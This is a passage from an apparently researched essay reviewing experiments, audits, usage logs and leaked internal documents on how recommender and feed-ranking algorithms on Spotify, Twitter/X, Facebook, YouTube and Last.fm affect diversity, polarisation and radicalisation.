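Fleder and Hosanagar's second recommender had done the opposite, making each customer's purchases more varied while concentrating sales overall. The difference is probably due in part to the comparison group. Spotify's control shelf was a popularity list that recommended the same ten podcasts to everyone in a demographic group, whereas Fleder and Hosanagar's simulated customers started without recommendations. A later field experiment by Lee and Hosanagar, which Holtz and colleagues discuss, also found that recommendations reduced variety across customers. It measured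 variety by product, whereas the main Spotify measures used categories.

The experiment provides little evidence about habits. The shelf disappeared once somebody had streamed or followed any podcast, and the effects shrank quickly after the two weeks ended. Spotify also removed the shelf for a while and gave everyone the personalised version in late May, so the later data are not a comparison of continued personalisation with continued popularity lists. Both groups' recommendations had the same objective, to increase podcast consumption, but the personalised ones were more effective.

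### Twitter's ranking and what users said they wanted

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared different objectives more directly. In February 2023, shortly before Twitter published its ranking weights, the researchers recruited 806 American users through an online survey platform. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each user. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed, then asked the user about all the tweets in random order.

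Each participant rated tweets from both feeds instead of being assigned to one. This design removes the effect of differences between people, but it cannot show how using one feed for months affects someone. The table gives the effect of engagement ranking compared with chronological order.

| Outcome | Difference in SD | P value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | < 0.001 |
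| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | < 0.001 |
| Hostility expressed toward the author's political opponents | +0.24 | < 0.001 |
| Reader's feelings toward the other political side | −0.17 | < 0.001 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 | 0.022 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 | 0.005 |

A P value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the two feeds were the same. Readers felt more of all four emotions the survey asked about with the engagement ranking: anger, sadness, anxiety and happiness. Milli and colleagues had expected it to make readers happier and less angry, since companies test their rankings partly on whether people come back. Among political tweets, the difference in expressed anger was even larger, at 0.75 SD.

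Twitter's own A/B tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking. Together with the last row of the table, this is some evidence for the conflict between impulses and considered preferences in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. The evidence is limited because users slightly preferred the engagement ranking's tweets overall, and preferred the chronological feed's only when the tweets were political. People may also give survey answers that are more respectable than their private choices.

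The researchers then made a third feed from the same twenty or so tweets. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user did not want more like it, and kept the top ten. Compared with the engagement ranking, this feed had less anger, sadness and anxiety, more happiness and fewer expressions of political hostility.

Almost all of the reduction in hostility came from removing tweets that attacked the reader's own side, while hostility toward the other side stayed about the same. The feed also contained fewer tweets from political opponents. When users say they don't want to see insults against their own party but do want to see insults against the other, their feed becomes calmer but more one-sided. Milli and colleagues found no significant difference between this feed and the engagement-ranked feed in how the tweets made readers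 feel about either side.

Many tweets tied because there were only three possible scores, and the researchers had broken the ties at random. When they instead broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility toward political opponents, the feed became much less hostile without increasing users' exposure to their own side. Users' stated wishes alone did not produce this result, so the remedy needs an extra rule about content. Both versions were exploratory and drew from only about twenty tweets, half of which the engagement ranking had selected. A company could search a far larger pool and might find civil tweets from the other side that people wanted to read.

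The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's American users as a whole. The algorithm also influenced the chronological feed, because people often follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them. A later experiment on X measured the size of this effect.

### Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, tested whether replacing an algorithmic feed changes people's politics. Academics collaborated on the work with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. According to Princeton SPIA (2023), the public-affairs school where Guess worked, the study covered about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users from October through December 2020. The researchers moved some of these consenting users to a feed that showed the newest posts first, while the control group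 kept the usual ranking.

People with chronological feeds spent substantially less time on both services. The change also altered the political content they saw, but it had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or on affective polarisation (hostility toward supporters of the other party).

With 23,000 people divided into groups of similar size, a simple comparison would have a margin of error of about 0.03 standard deviations. The Facebook result is therefore good evidence that this change, over these months, did not have a large effect on the average participant's attitudes.

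Critics have objected to the chronological feed as a baseline. Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies* points out that the chronological feed showed users more untrustworthy content, and that the result depends on which posts are eligible for the feed. A chronological feed of original posts by friends might perform very differently. If the usual ranking and its replacement each had bad effects, these could cancel out in the comparison. The same article argues that answers to questions about stable attitudes seldom change in response to short-term changes in a product.

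Researchers have also disputed which algorithm the control group was using. Around the election, Facebook introduced temporary emergency measures to limit misinformation and inflammatory posts. In a 2024 letter to *Science*, the journal that had published the study, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues argued that these measures had reduced the misinformation in the algorithmic feed while the experiment was running. Because users were randomly assigned, the comparison is still valid for the feeds they had at the time. But if Bagchi and colleagues are right, the study can't show how a chronological feed would have compared with the ranking Facebook used before the measures.

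People in the chronological group still read posts by friends, politicians and publishers who were competing for attention in the algorithmic feed. If the ranking had made those posts angrier, the comparison would not have shown it.

### Twenty-three minutes of video

Many people have worried that YouTube creates "filter bubbles", in which viewers see only one side, or leads them down "rabbit holes" toward more extreme material. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this in four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants. The researchers altered the real algorithm's recommendations to create such conditions.

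Participants watched videos on a custom-built site instead of YouTube for an average of 23 minutes and then answered questions about their views, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*. Manipulating the recommendations had only limited effects on what people believed.

Because the researchers controlled the recommendations, they could create slanted lists without waiting for the algorithm to produce them. But a single session cannot test the usual version of the rabbit-hole theory, in which a person's viewing changes over weeks or months. An earlier version of the paper had the broader title *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (Liu, Baum and colleagues, 2023), and the published title narrows the claim to short-term exposure. In the earlier version, the researchers also warned that academic experiments can detect only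 effects above a certain size. An effect too small to find after 23 minutes could still matter if it accumulated, though the experiments give no reason to think it does.

### Moving hostile posts up or down on X

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that changed a narrower part of the feed. A browser extension intercepted participants' For You feeds on X, and a language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile and made up 10.6% of what participants saw before the treatment began.

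A total of 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans completed the researchers' two experiments in the summer of 2024. In one, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed for half of the 727 participants, which cut their exposure to those posts by 91.2%. In the other, it added hostile posts that matched the user's politics for half of the 529 participants, which raised their exposure by 23.1%. The treatment lasted a week and followed three days with no changes to the feed.

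The main outcome was participants' warmth toward the other party, which they rated from 0 to 100 on a "feeling thermometer". They gave these ratings in short questionnaires in the feed and in a survey after the experiment.

| Treatment | Warmth in the feed | Warmth after the experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fewer hostile posts | +3.24 (1.21 to 5.27) | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) |
| More hostile posts | −2.56 (−4.53 to −0.59) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |

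Two of these intervals come close to zero, so either follow-up result would be fairly weak evidence on its own. Together they are stronger evidence, because the two treatments had opposite effects and the answers given in the feed agreed with those given afterwards. Removing nine-tenths of the hostile posts had about as large an effect as adding a quarter more, which is odd, but the intervals are wide enough that the true effects could be quite different.

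Piccardi and colleagues compare the size of the changes to about three years of growth in hostility between American parties. The follow-up survey came only a day after the treatment ended, so the study didn't test whether the effect lasted. Anger and sadness also changed by about 4 or 5 points out of 100 while people were using the feed, but those changes were no longer significant in the follow-up survey.

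Removing hostile posts did not significantly change time spent, likes or reposts, but the sample was too small to rule out a commercially important loss of engagement. In the second experiment, the repost rate was 1.07% with extra hostile posts and 0.52% without them, and even this twofold difference was not statistically significant.

The participants had agreed to use X daily on a computer, at least 5% of the posts in their feeds were about politics or social issues, and the experiment took place in the run-up to a presidential election. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain warned that these conditions make people more emotionally sensitive, so the effects may be smaller among ordinary users in quieter times.

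The experiment shows that hostile posts affect how people feel about the other party, but not that X's objective puts those posts in the feed. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, so a ranking based on engagement would favour politics. But hostile political posts did not get more engagement than moderate ones.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Joining an algorithmic feed and leaving one may not have equal and opposite effects. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) studied both changes in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, they recruited active American users of X through the survey company YouGov and paid them to use a randomly assigned feed, either the algorithmic For You feed or the chronological Following feed, for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, roughly three-quarters had been using the algorithmic feed before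 the experiment. Because assignment was random, some people in each group switched feeds and the rest kept the one they had.

| Outcome, in SD | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Engagement with X | +0.14 (0.03 to 0.25) | −0.06 (−0.12 to 0.01) |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 (0.02 to 0.20) | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 (0.01 to 0.16) | 0.00 |
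| Pro-Kremlin views on Ukraine | +0.12 (0.03 to 0.21) | +0.01 |
| All policy and news questions combined | +0.12 (0.04 to 0.21) | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

None of the effects of switching the algorithm off was statistically significant. The combined effect of switching it on would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th in the conservative direction. In one of the questions behind these scores, about 25% of people who switched to the algorithm described the criminal investigations into Donald Trump as unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed, a difference of 5.5 percentage points (0.8 to 10.2).

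Sample size alone does not seem to explain the asymmetry, because the group that could switch the algorithm off was about three times as large as the other. If switching it off had undone the effect of switching it on, the combined score should have fallen by about 0.12 SD. It rose by 0.02 SD, with a margin of error of roughly 0.04.

Gauthier and colleagues found a likely explanation in the accounts people followed. They collected the first 100 posts that some participants would have seen in each feed. The algorithmic feed showed 20% more conservative posts and 3% more liberal ones than the chronological feed, with 27% more posts by political activists and 58% fewer by news organisations. After seven weeks, 11.7% of the people who had switched to the algorithm followed a conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who had not (the estimated difference ranges from 0.5 to 7.0 points).

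Posts from those accounts then appeared in the chronological feed too. In the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9.0 percentage points higher (2.6 to 15.5) than in the feeds of people who had not. A person who later turned the algorithm off would still follow those accounts and see their posts. This could also explain why Guess and colleagues found no political effect on Facebook and Instagram, where they tested only switching the algorithm off.

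The main weakness of this explanation is that users were not randomly assigned to their initial feeds. X made the algorithmic feed the default, so people on the chronological feed had opted out. They were older, more educated and more interested in news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the two groups to match on such characteristics and got similar results, but people who opt out might also differ in ways that no survey recorded, such as how strongly they react to unfamiliar posts.

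Democrats' views hardly changed, and the effect seems to have come from Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to be sure. Most participants reported their own compliance with the assigned feed, and about 85% said they had used it always or most of the time.

The experiment compares two complete feeds, so it can't show whether the change came from reordering posts or from adding posts by accounts the user did not follow. It also can't show why conservative posts did better. They may have attracted more of the reactions that raised a post in X's ranking, or somebody at the company may have favoured them in another way.

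### Why the results differ

The five studies of feeds and video seem to disagree about whether algorithms affect politics, but they tested quite different things.

| Study | Service and year | Exposure | What changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Milli and colleagues | Twitter, 2023 | About 20 tweets | Order by engagement, time or stated preference |
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Up to three months | Algorithm switched off |
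| Liu and colleagues | Copy of a video site, published 2025 | 23 minutes on average | Slant of the recommended videos |
| Piccardi and colleagues | X, 2024 | One week | Number of hostile political posts |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X, 2023 | Seven weeks | Algorithm switched on or off |

Length of exposure explains part of the pattern. Participants in Liu's experiments watched for 23 minutes, while those in Piccardi's had X open for an average of 44 minutes a day, or about five hours over the treatment week. But a week of reranking changed feelings toward the other party, while up to three months of chronological order did not, so longer exposure does not always produce a larger effect.

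The difference between those two results probably has more to do with what each experiment changed. Piccardi's extension removed almost all posts of one kind, chosen because earlier research suggested that they increase hostility. A chronological feed replaces the whole ranking, and some of the resulting changes may work against each other. The expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain similarly says that adjusting people's exposure to different ideologies often does little, while reducing hostility has a measurable effect.

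The results also depend on which outcome is measured. Like Guess and colleagues, Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on affective polarisation, but they did find one on opinions about current events, which are presumably easier to change than party loyalty. Milli's participants reported their feelings immediately after reading each tweet, so their answers could include reactions that fade within minutes. If all three teams had reported only a general measure of polarisation some weeks later, their results might have looked more alike.

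Results from one service also may not apply to another, or to the same service a few years later. X's algorithm in 2023 favoured conservative activists over news organisations. A feed that promoted both parties' activists equally might have had no average effect on conservative opinion, even if it changed individuals' views just as much. Gauthier and colleagues add that a company can change its algorithm during a study without telling the researchers.

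None of these experiments put people on a live feed optimised for something other than engagement and followed them for months. Guess and Gauthier compared algorithmic feeds with feeds that had no ranking model, and Liu and Piccardi changed the content but not the system's objective. Milli's stated-preference feed had a different objective, but it consisted of ten tweets that the users had already read. Apart from companies' own tests of survey-based ranking, the experiments therefore provide more evidence about how certain content affects people than about what would happen if a service replaced its objective.

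Music Lab could measure effects on a whole community because each group of participants had its own separate market. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) applies a related idea to political content, combining simulations with interactive experiments in which the ranking changed as people used it. It concludes that rewarding engagement and personalising the ranking both increased extremism and polarisation. Its experiments had hundreds of participants, whereas Salganik and colleagues needed more than 14,000 for their markets to settle into reasonably stable rankings of just 48 songs.

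## Audits and usage logs: what deployed recommenders show and what people consume

Most of the experiments above needed a company's help, or volunteers who let researchers alter what they saw. Researchers can study a live service without either by auditing it or analysing usage logs. In an audit, they record what the service offers to accounts they control. Usage logs show what people watched, played or rated, sometimes over many years.

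An audit usually relies on automated accounts, often called sock puppets. A program opens videos by a fixed rule, such as always clicking the top suggestion, and saves the recommendations it gets. The researchers know everything the account has done, but nobody watches videos that way. An account without a viewing history also misses the feedback loop between a user's habits and the service's recommendations. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (2022) argues that audits with such accounts probably underestimate how often recommendations lead toward extreme content, and favours giving each account a viewing history first. Researchers then have to choose that history, and *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) objects that one earlier audit assumed far more extreme viewing than any real user does.

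Usage logs record real choices, but it is hard to tell which of them the recommender caused. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of a shopper who visits Amazon for winter gloves and clicks on a recommended hat. The log records a click on a recommendation, although the shopper might have searched for a hat anyway. Earlier estimates that recommenders generate roughly 10–30% of a site's activity and revenue counted clicks like this, so they are probably too high. Viewing logs also omit the recommendations that people ignored. If a service keeps recommending extreme videos and a viewer keeps refusing them, the log looks the same as if the service had never recommended any.

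### Narrowing on MovieLens and Spotify

The builders of GroupLens worried in 1994 that readers would split into small tribes. In *Exploring the filter bubble* (2014), Nguyen, Hui, Joseph Konstan of the GroupLens project and two others looked for narrowing among MovieLens users. The study drew on 17 years of records, according to the computing magazine Communications of the ACM.

In a summary of the work, Nguyen (2014) explains that the researchers dropped each user's first 15 ratings, which MovieLens had prompted, and the ratings from the following three months, when people might still be rating films they had seen before joining. They divided the remaining ratings into blocks of ten and used descriptive tags to measure how similar the films in each block were. Users who had taken a recommendation in at least half of their blocks formed the "following" group, and those who had never taken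 one formed the "ignoring" group.

As people rated more films, MovieLens recommended a slightly narrower range to them, and the films they watched also became more alike. But users who followed the recommendations narrowed less than those who ignored them, and rated the films they watched more highly. Nguyen suggests that tastes narrow naturally as they develop and that recommendations can slow this down. A simulation by Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar, in *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble*, reproduces the pattern, but also finds that different users become more like each other as a side effect.

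I would treat the comparison with some caution because nobody assigned users to the groups, so the followers may have been more curious people who would have kept exploring anyway. The study also leaves out everyone who took recommendations only occasionally. Its results still count against the idea that following recommendations must confine people to an ever-smaller set of films.

Spotify's logs seem to point the other way. Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, measured how similar the songs in each person's listening were. Spotify describes every song by 40 numbers, learned from more than 850 million playlists, so that songs that often share a playlist have similar numbers. The researchers averaged these numbers over everything a person played and calculated how close each song was to that average:

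GS = Σ wⱼ × cos(sⱼ, μ) / Σ wⱼ

Here sⱼ is the list of numbers for song *j*, wⱼ is how often the person played it, and μ is the average of the person's lists. The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. GS stands for generalist-specialist, and a high score means narrow listening. For example, if each song had two numbers instead of 40, someone who played songs (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) equally often would score 0.95, and someone who played songs (1, 0) and (0, 1) equally often would score 0.71.

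Anderson and colleagues calculated separate diversity scores for "organic" listening, such as searches and people's own collections, and "programmed" listening, such as Discover Weekly and song-based radio. In July 2019, programmed listening was less diverse than organic listening for the vast majority of subscribers. Between July 2018 and July 2019, people whose listening became more diverse also tended to shift away from programmed listening.

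Neither result proves that the recommender narrowed anyone's taste. People may turn on the radio when they want more of the same and search when they want something different. Playlists chosen by Spotify's editors also counted as programmed. The score also depends partly on how many songs it covers, since one song always scores 1, while four equally played and unrelated songs score 0.5. A listener who plays only a few recommended songs will therefore tend to look narrow in their recommended listening.

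In the same logs, diversity is linked to Spotify's income. Anderson and colleagues compared people who had been about equally active in July 2018 and checked their status a year later. The figures are percentage points above or below Spotify's average.

| Group and outcome | Narrowest listeners | Most diverse listeners |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Least active subscribers: left | +30 | +5 |
| Highly active subscribers: left | +3 | −7 |
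| Most active free users: began to pay | +3 | +38 |

These large differences raise the possibility that recommendations which get plays today make people less likely to stay subscribed. But Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that diverse listening may just be a sign of loving music. A person's diversity score was fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.56 between one July and the next, so it may mostly reflect a lasting trait. If so, pushing a narrow listener toward more varied songs would not necessarily keep them subscribed.

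Evidence from music logs on whether listeners are becoming more alike is also mixed. *Streaming Services and the Homogenization of Music Consumption* (2020) examines people who adopted Spotify. Adopters listened to a larger set of music, which makes overlap more likely by chance. Two people who each pick 10 artists at random from 100 will share one on average, or 10% of their lists, but if they each pick 30, they will share nine on average, or 30%. After adjusting for this, the study found that adopting Spotify made people's listening less alike, especially among heavy users. Spotify also gives people a huge catalogue at no extra cost per song, so its recommendations may have contributed little to this change.

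*Follow the guides* (2021) divides a streaming service's users into four types and finds that algorithmic and editorial recommendations can have opposite effects on diversity, depending on the type of user. It also compares users' listening with popular French radio stations. The stations were usually more repetitive, but they often played more songs by less popular artists.

### Popularity on Last.fm

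Last.fm showed listeners similar artists for each artist, so a researcher could collect the links between artists without imitating a user. In *Music Recommendation and Discovery in the Long Tail*, Celma Herrada (2009) gathered up to 20 links for each of about 123,000 artists. He divided the artists by number of plays into a head of 82 artists, a middle and a long tail. For comparison, he collected links chosen by the editors of All Music Guide, a reference site, and built a third set by analysing recordings.

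He then calculated what would happen to somebody who started at a star and kept clicking on similar artists at random.

| Source of the links | One click from a star to the tail | One click from the tail to the tail | Clicks for a 40% chance of being in the tail | Long-run share of time in the tail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last.fm | 0% | 82.6% | 5 | 54.2% |
| Human editors | 33.3% | 53.6% | 2 | 42.9% |
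| Sound of the recordings | 28.8% | 49.4% | 2 | 41.3% |

On Last.fm, no link led directly from a famous band to an obscure one. Someone starting at a famous band had a 54.7% chance of reaching a moderately popular one on the first click, and from there a 22.8% chance of reaching an obscure one on the second. The chance of reaching an obscure band in two clicks was therefore about 12%, compared with 41% using the editors' links.

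The last column shows that somebody who clicked for long enough would spend more time in the tail on Last.fm than with the other links, because the tail is hard to leave. The usual reading of these results, that Last.fm simply favours stars, is therefore incomplete. The main problem is the separation between famous and obscure artists. Celma Herrada points out that the separation doesn't much help people who already listen to obscure music either, since a fan of a little-known band probably knows the singer's solo project and the other bands it has worked with.

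Artists with more plays tended to appear on more lists of similar artists (a correlation of 0.62). But of the ten artists who appeared most often, only R.E.M. and U2 were mainstream stars, and most of the rest were jazz musicians. Celma Herrada suggests that early users' choices shaped the links that later users followed, which would be a feedback loop. His data are a snapshot, though, so they cannot show whether the links changed as people used them. He also did not record which links people clicked.

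*The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Music Recommendation* (2019) uses Last.fm's logs to examine which listeners popularity bias disadvantages. It repeats for music a study of films by Abdollahpouri and others, testing six recommendation algorithms on 3,000 listeners grouped by how mainstream their tastes were. For about a third of these listeners, at least 20% of the artists in their profiles were outside the most popular fifth.

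*Transparency, Privacy, and Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2024) reviews this work and its follow-ups, which ran to 2022. Popularity bias was strongest for an algorithm that recommends the most popular artists to everyone. Two personalised methods, one of them a form of matrix factorisation, also predicted less accurately for people with unusual tastes. All but one of the personalised algorithms increased popularity bias more for women than for men.

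These are tests of algorithms that the researchers trained themselves, not audits of Last.fm. They show that common methods trained on real listening data serve some listeners worse than others. This is to be expected, because collaborative filtering has fewer similar people to learn from when someone's tastes are rare. A music service may correct for the problem or make it worse in ways an offline test would miss.

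### Extreme content on YouTube

YouTube changed its recommender in 2019, and the company said the changes reduced viewing of "borderline content and harmful misinformation" by 50–70%. Tests of the rabbit-hole theory from before and after the changes may therefore describe quite different systems.

*Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues, 2019) combined a log study with an audit. It classified channels into three political communities, described here from least to most extreme. The "Intellectual Dark Web" consists of academics and podcast hosts who discuss controversial subjects. "Alt-lite" channels deny supporting white supremacy but often flirt with related ideas. "Alt-right" channels promote fringe ideas such as a white ethnostate. Large media channels served as a comparison group.

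The log contained more than 72 million comments. Of the people who had commented only on the two milder communities in 2017 and whom the researchers could still track, about 12% commented on an Alt-right video in 2018. The rate was much lower for people who started on the media channels. The researchers could trace roughly 40% of Alt-right commenters in 2018 to people who had once commented only on the milder communities.

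This is good evidence that many people moved from one audience to the other, but it doesn't show that their views changed or that YouTube moved them. The largest Alt-lite channel in the sample had 727 million views, compared with 62 million for the largest Alt-right one. Someone who already held extreme views would probably come across the bigger channel first, and in the comments this would look like radicalisation. Most viewers also never comment, and those who do may be unusually committed. (The comments do at least seem to come from supporters. Of 900 that the researchers checked, only five criticised the video.)

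For the audit, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues collected over 2 million unpersonalised recommendations between May and July 2019, then simulated users who followed five recommendations in a row. About 4% of simulated users who started from Alt-lite channels and followed YouTube's suggestions of related channels reached an Alt-right channel, compared with about 0.05% of those who followed recommended videos instead. The video figure is probably too high, because the simulation excluded recommendations that led outside the sample, which made up more than 75% of the total. Personalised recommendations might have given different results.

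*Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2020) analysed web browsing that a research company recorded from a panel of Americans between 2016 and 2019. Viewers of far-right content were more engaged than average but remained a small and stable share of people who watched news on YouTube. Their viewing matched their preferences elsewhere on the web. The study found no evidence that recommendations systematically caused this viewing, and no clear evidence that "anti-woke" channels led people to the far right.

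These findings conflict less than they appear to. Suppose a million people watch milder channels, 10,000 watch Alt-right ones, and 40% of the second group came from the first. Those 4,000 people are a large part of the Alt-right audience but only 0.4% of the milder one. If a similar number of people stop watching Alt-right channels each year, the far-right share of viewers also stays stable. The browsing study therefore suggests that mass radicalisation is unlikely, but it could easily miss a few thousand people whom the recommender had influenced.

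Annie Chen and colleagues (2023) combined a national survey with browser software to study viewing in 2020, after the changes. According to Liu and colleagues, the study found that few people watched extreme channels, and those who did tended to score high on hostile sexism and mostly already subscribed to the channels they watched. A subscription suggests that the viewer wants the videos but, as Liu and colleagues point out, it doesn't show how the viewer first found the channel.

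### Bots that copy real viewers

The 2023 study by Hosseinmardi and colleagues tried to separate what viewers choose from what YouTube recommends. The researchers used the histories of 125 people from a browsing panel that ran from October 2021 to December 2022, and deliberately included many heavy viewers of far-right videos. For each person, four logged-in bots watched the same 60 videos in the same order, so YouTube had the same information about all of them. One bot then watched the next 60 videos the person had chosen. The other three followed recommendations. One always took the top video in the sidebar, another took a random video from the sidebar, and the third took a random video from the home page.

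Each video received a partisan score based on its channel, with zero in the centre and positive numbers on the right. The researchers then calculated:

preference = score of the person's own videos − score of the recommended videos

Suppose the next 60 videos a person watches average 0.20 and the recommended ones average 0.12. An ordinary audit would record only the 0.12 and report that YouTube recommends right-wing videos. Comparing the two averages shows that the recommendations were more moderate than what the person went on to watch. If the recommended videos had averaged 0.25, YouTube would have been pushing the person further right.

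On average, bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real person did. The difference was small for centrists and large for the heaviest far-right viewers. Home-page recommendations were the most moderate. The gap did not change noticeably over the 60 videos, so following recommendations for longer did not lead to more extreme videos. Results were similar for people who watched mostly far-left videos. When the researchers scored videos by popularity instead of politics, the recommender had no consistent effect.

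They also tested how quickly YouTube adjusts when someone's viewing changes. Bots watched either 30 or 120 videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switched to a moderate viewer's. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 moderate ones, however long the earlier history had been. On the home page, a few remained after 90 moderate videos, and the recommendations became moderate more slowly for the bots with the longer history. A person who has lost interest in far-right videos could therefore keep seeing them on the home page for some time.

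I think this is the strongest of the YouTube studies, but the "preference" it measures also depends on what YouTube recommended. If YouTube offers someone 30 videos and they always pick the most extreme, a bot that picks at random will watch more moderate videos, and the method will attribute the whole difference to the person. That attribution may be right, but YouTube still supplied the extreme video. The method also cannot detect whether earlier recommendations helped form the person's taste before the experiment.

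The findings are also limited because the histories came only from desktop computers and the bots compressed several months of viewing into two or three days. Scoring by channel also misses differences among videos from the same channel.

| Study | Evidence | Period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Horta Ribeiro and colleagues | Comments | Up to 2018, before the changes |
| Horta Ribeiro and colleagues | Recommendations without personalisation | May to July 2019, the year of the changes |
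| Hosseinmardi and colleagues, panel | Web browsing | 2016 to 2019, mostly before |
| Annie Chen and colleagues | Browsing and survey | 2020, after |
| Hosseinmardi and colleagues, bots | Personalised recommendations | Early 2023, after |

Usage logs and bot experiments both indicate that YouTube did not steadily move the average viewer toward extreme videos, and that people's own preferences explain much of who watches such videos. For the period before 2019, however, the evidence comes only from logs, because no one ran the counterfactual bots on the older system and outsiders can't recreate it. The early warnings about YouTube may have been exaggerated, or the company may have fixed a real problem.

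### What outsiders cannot hold fixed

None of these studies can show what optimising watch time, or any other objective, did to viewers. To test that, researchers would have to change the objective and keep everything else the same, including the catalogue, the candidate generator, the page design and the rules for removing or demoting content. Outsiders see only the combined output of the objective and these other parts.

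Suppose YouTube's system estimates that a user will watch a conspiracy video for 8 minutes and a news report for 6. Ranking by watch time puts the conspiracy video first. If the company adds a rule that halves the score of borderline content, the conspiracy video's score drops to 4 and the news report ranks first. An audit before the rule would find that YouTube promotes conspiracy theories, and one afterwards would find that it promotes news, although the system estimates watch time the same way in both cases. The moderate recommendations of 2023 might similarly reflect YouTube's rules on borderline content, its satisfaction surveys or something else.

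Celma Herrada's comparison also doesn't establish that an objective alone caused Last.fm's links to separate stars from obscure bands. Last.fm's links and the editors' links were based on different data and methods, and they covered different artists.

Using Spotify's own system, Anderson and colleagues spent a week testing three ways to rank songs for 540,000 free users of seven playlists, each devoted to one decade's music. They changed only the ranking within each playlist. Ranking by similarity to a user's taste, instead of by popularity, raised plays by 25.66% among narrow listeners and 10.03% among diverse ones. A model trained to predict whether people would finish a song then added less than 2% to plays in both groups. It also reduced skips by 9.76% among narrow listeners, but diverse listeners skipped slightly more. The researchers did not report whether any of the rankings changed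 how varied people's listening was.

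## Internal documents and court records: Facebook, YouTube and TikTok

Companies can run ranking tests that outside auditors cannot, but they seldom publish the results. Some results became public because employees leaked internal documents or plaintiffs obtained them in lawsuits. These documents can show what staff knew, what they tested and why an executive refused a change. But the people who released them chose which ones to release, and a memo may contain only one employee's opinion or a plan the company later dropped.

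The largest collection of internal documents comes from Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager who gave them to American regulators and Congress in 2021. They cover a change to Facebook's News Feed in unusual detail.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its feed would favour posts that got friends and family talking to each other. Mosseri (2018), the head of News Feed, wrote in *Bringing People Closer Together* that the company would predict which posts people might want to discuss with their friends and show those higher in the feed. Publishers' posts and videos would lose space. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said research had found that passive viewing was worse for people than contact with others, and that he expected people to spend less time on Facebook.

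The company also had a commercial reason. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) report in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, based on the leaked documents, that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017 and that people had been writing fewer posts of their own for years. Staff feared that users might eventually leave. An employee gave both reasons in an internal training video.

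Facebook called its new measure meaningful social interactions, or MSI. Each interaction earned a post points, and the feed favoured posts that the system predicted would earn more. Managers also used MSI as a launch metric, judging changes to the feed partly by whether they raised or lowered MSI.

The team had little more than a month to choose the points. According to Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, it surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. It also used experiments in which some posts got extra likes or comments, to estimate how much each kind of feedback encouraged people to post again. The points therefore partly measured what kept people posting. Many people surveyed placed little value on having their posts reshared, but a reshare without added text still earned five times as many points as a like.

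At launch, a like was worth 1 point and an emoji reaction 5. A "significant" comment, generally one with at least five words or symbols, was worth 30, as was a reshare with at least that much text. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number that depended on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. Published accounts differ on replies to event invitations. Metz reports 15 points for accepting, while Hagey and Horwitz report 30 for accepting and 5 for other replies.

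### One post under the old and new weights

Facebook had introduced five emoji reactions in addition to the like: love, haha, wow, sad and angry. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) traces the weight of the angry reaction through the documents. The weight was 5 in 2017, and Facebook cut it to 4 in 2018. In 2020 Facebook lowered all the reactions to 1.5, and that September it set angry to zero and raised love and sad to 2.

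The table applies the launch weights and the late-2020 weights to an invented post accusing a politician of corruption. It leaves out the multipliers for closeness and assumes that the weights of comments and reshares stayed the same.

| Interaction | Number | Points, early 2018 | Points, late 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Like | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Love | 10 | 50 | 20 |
| Angry | 60 | 300 | 0 |
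| Reshare without text | 20 | 100 | 100 |
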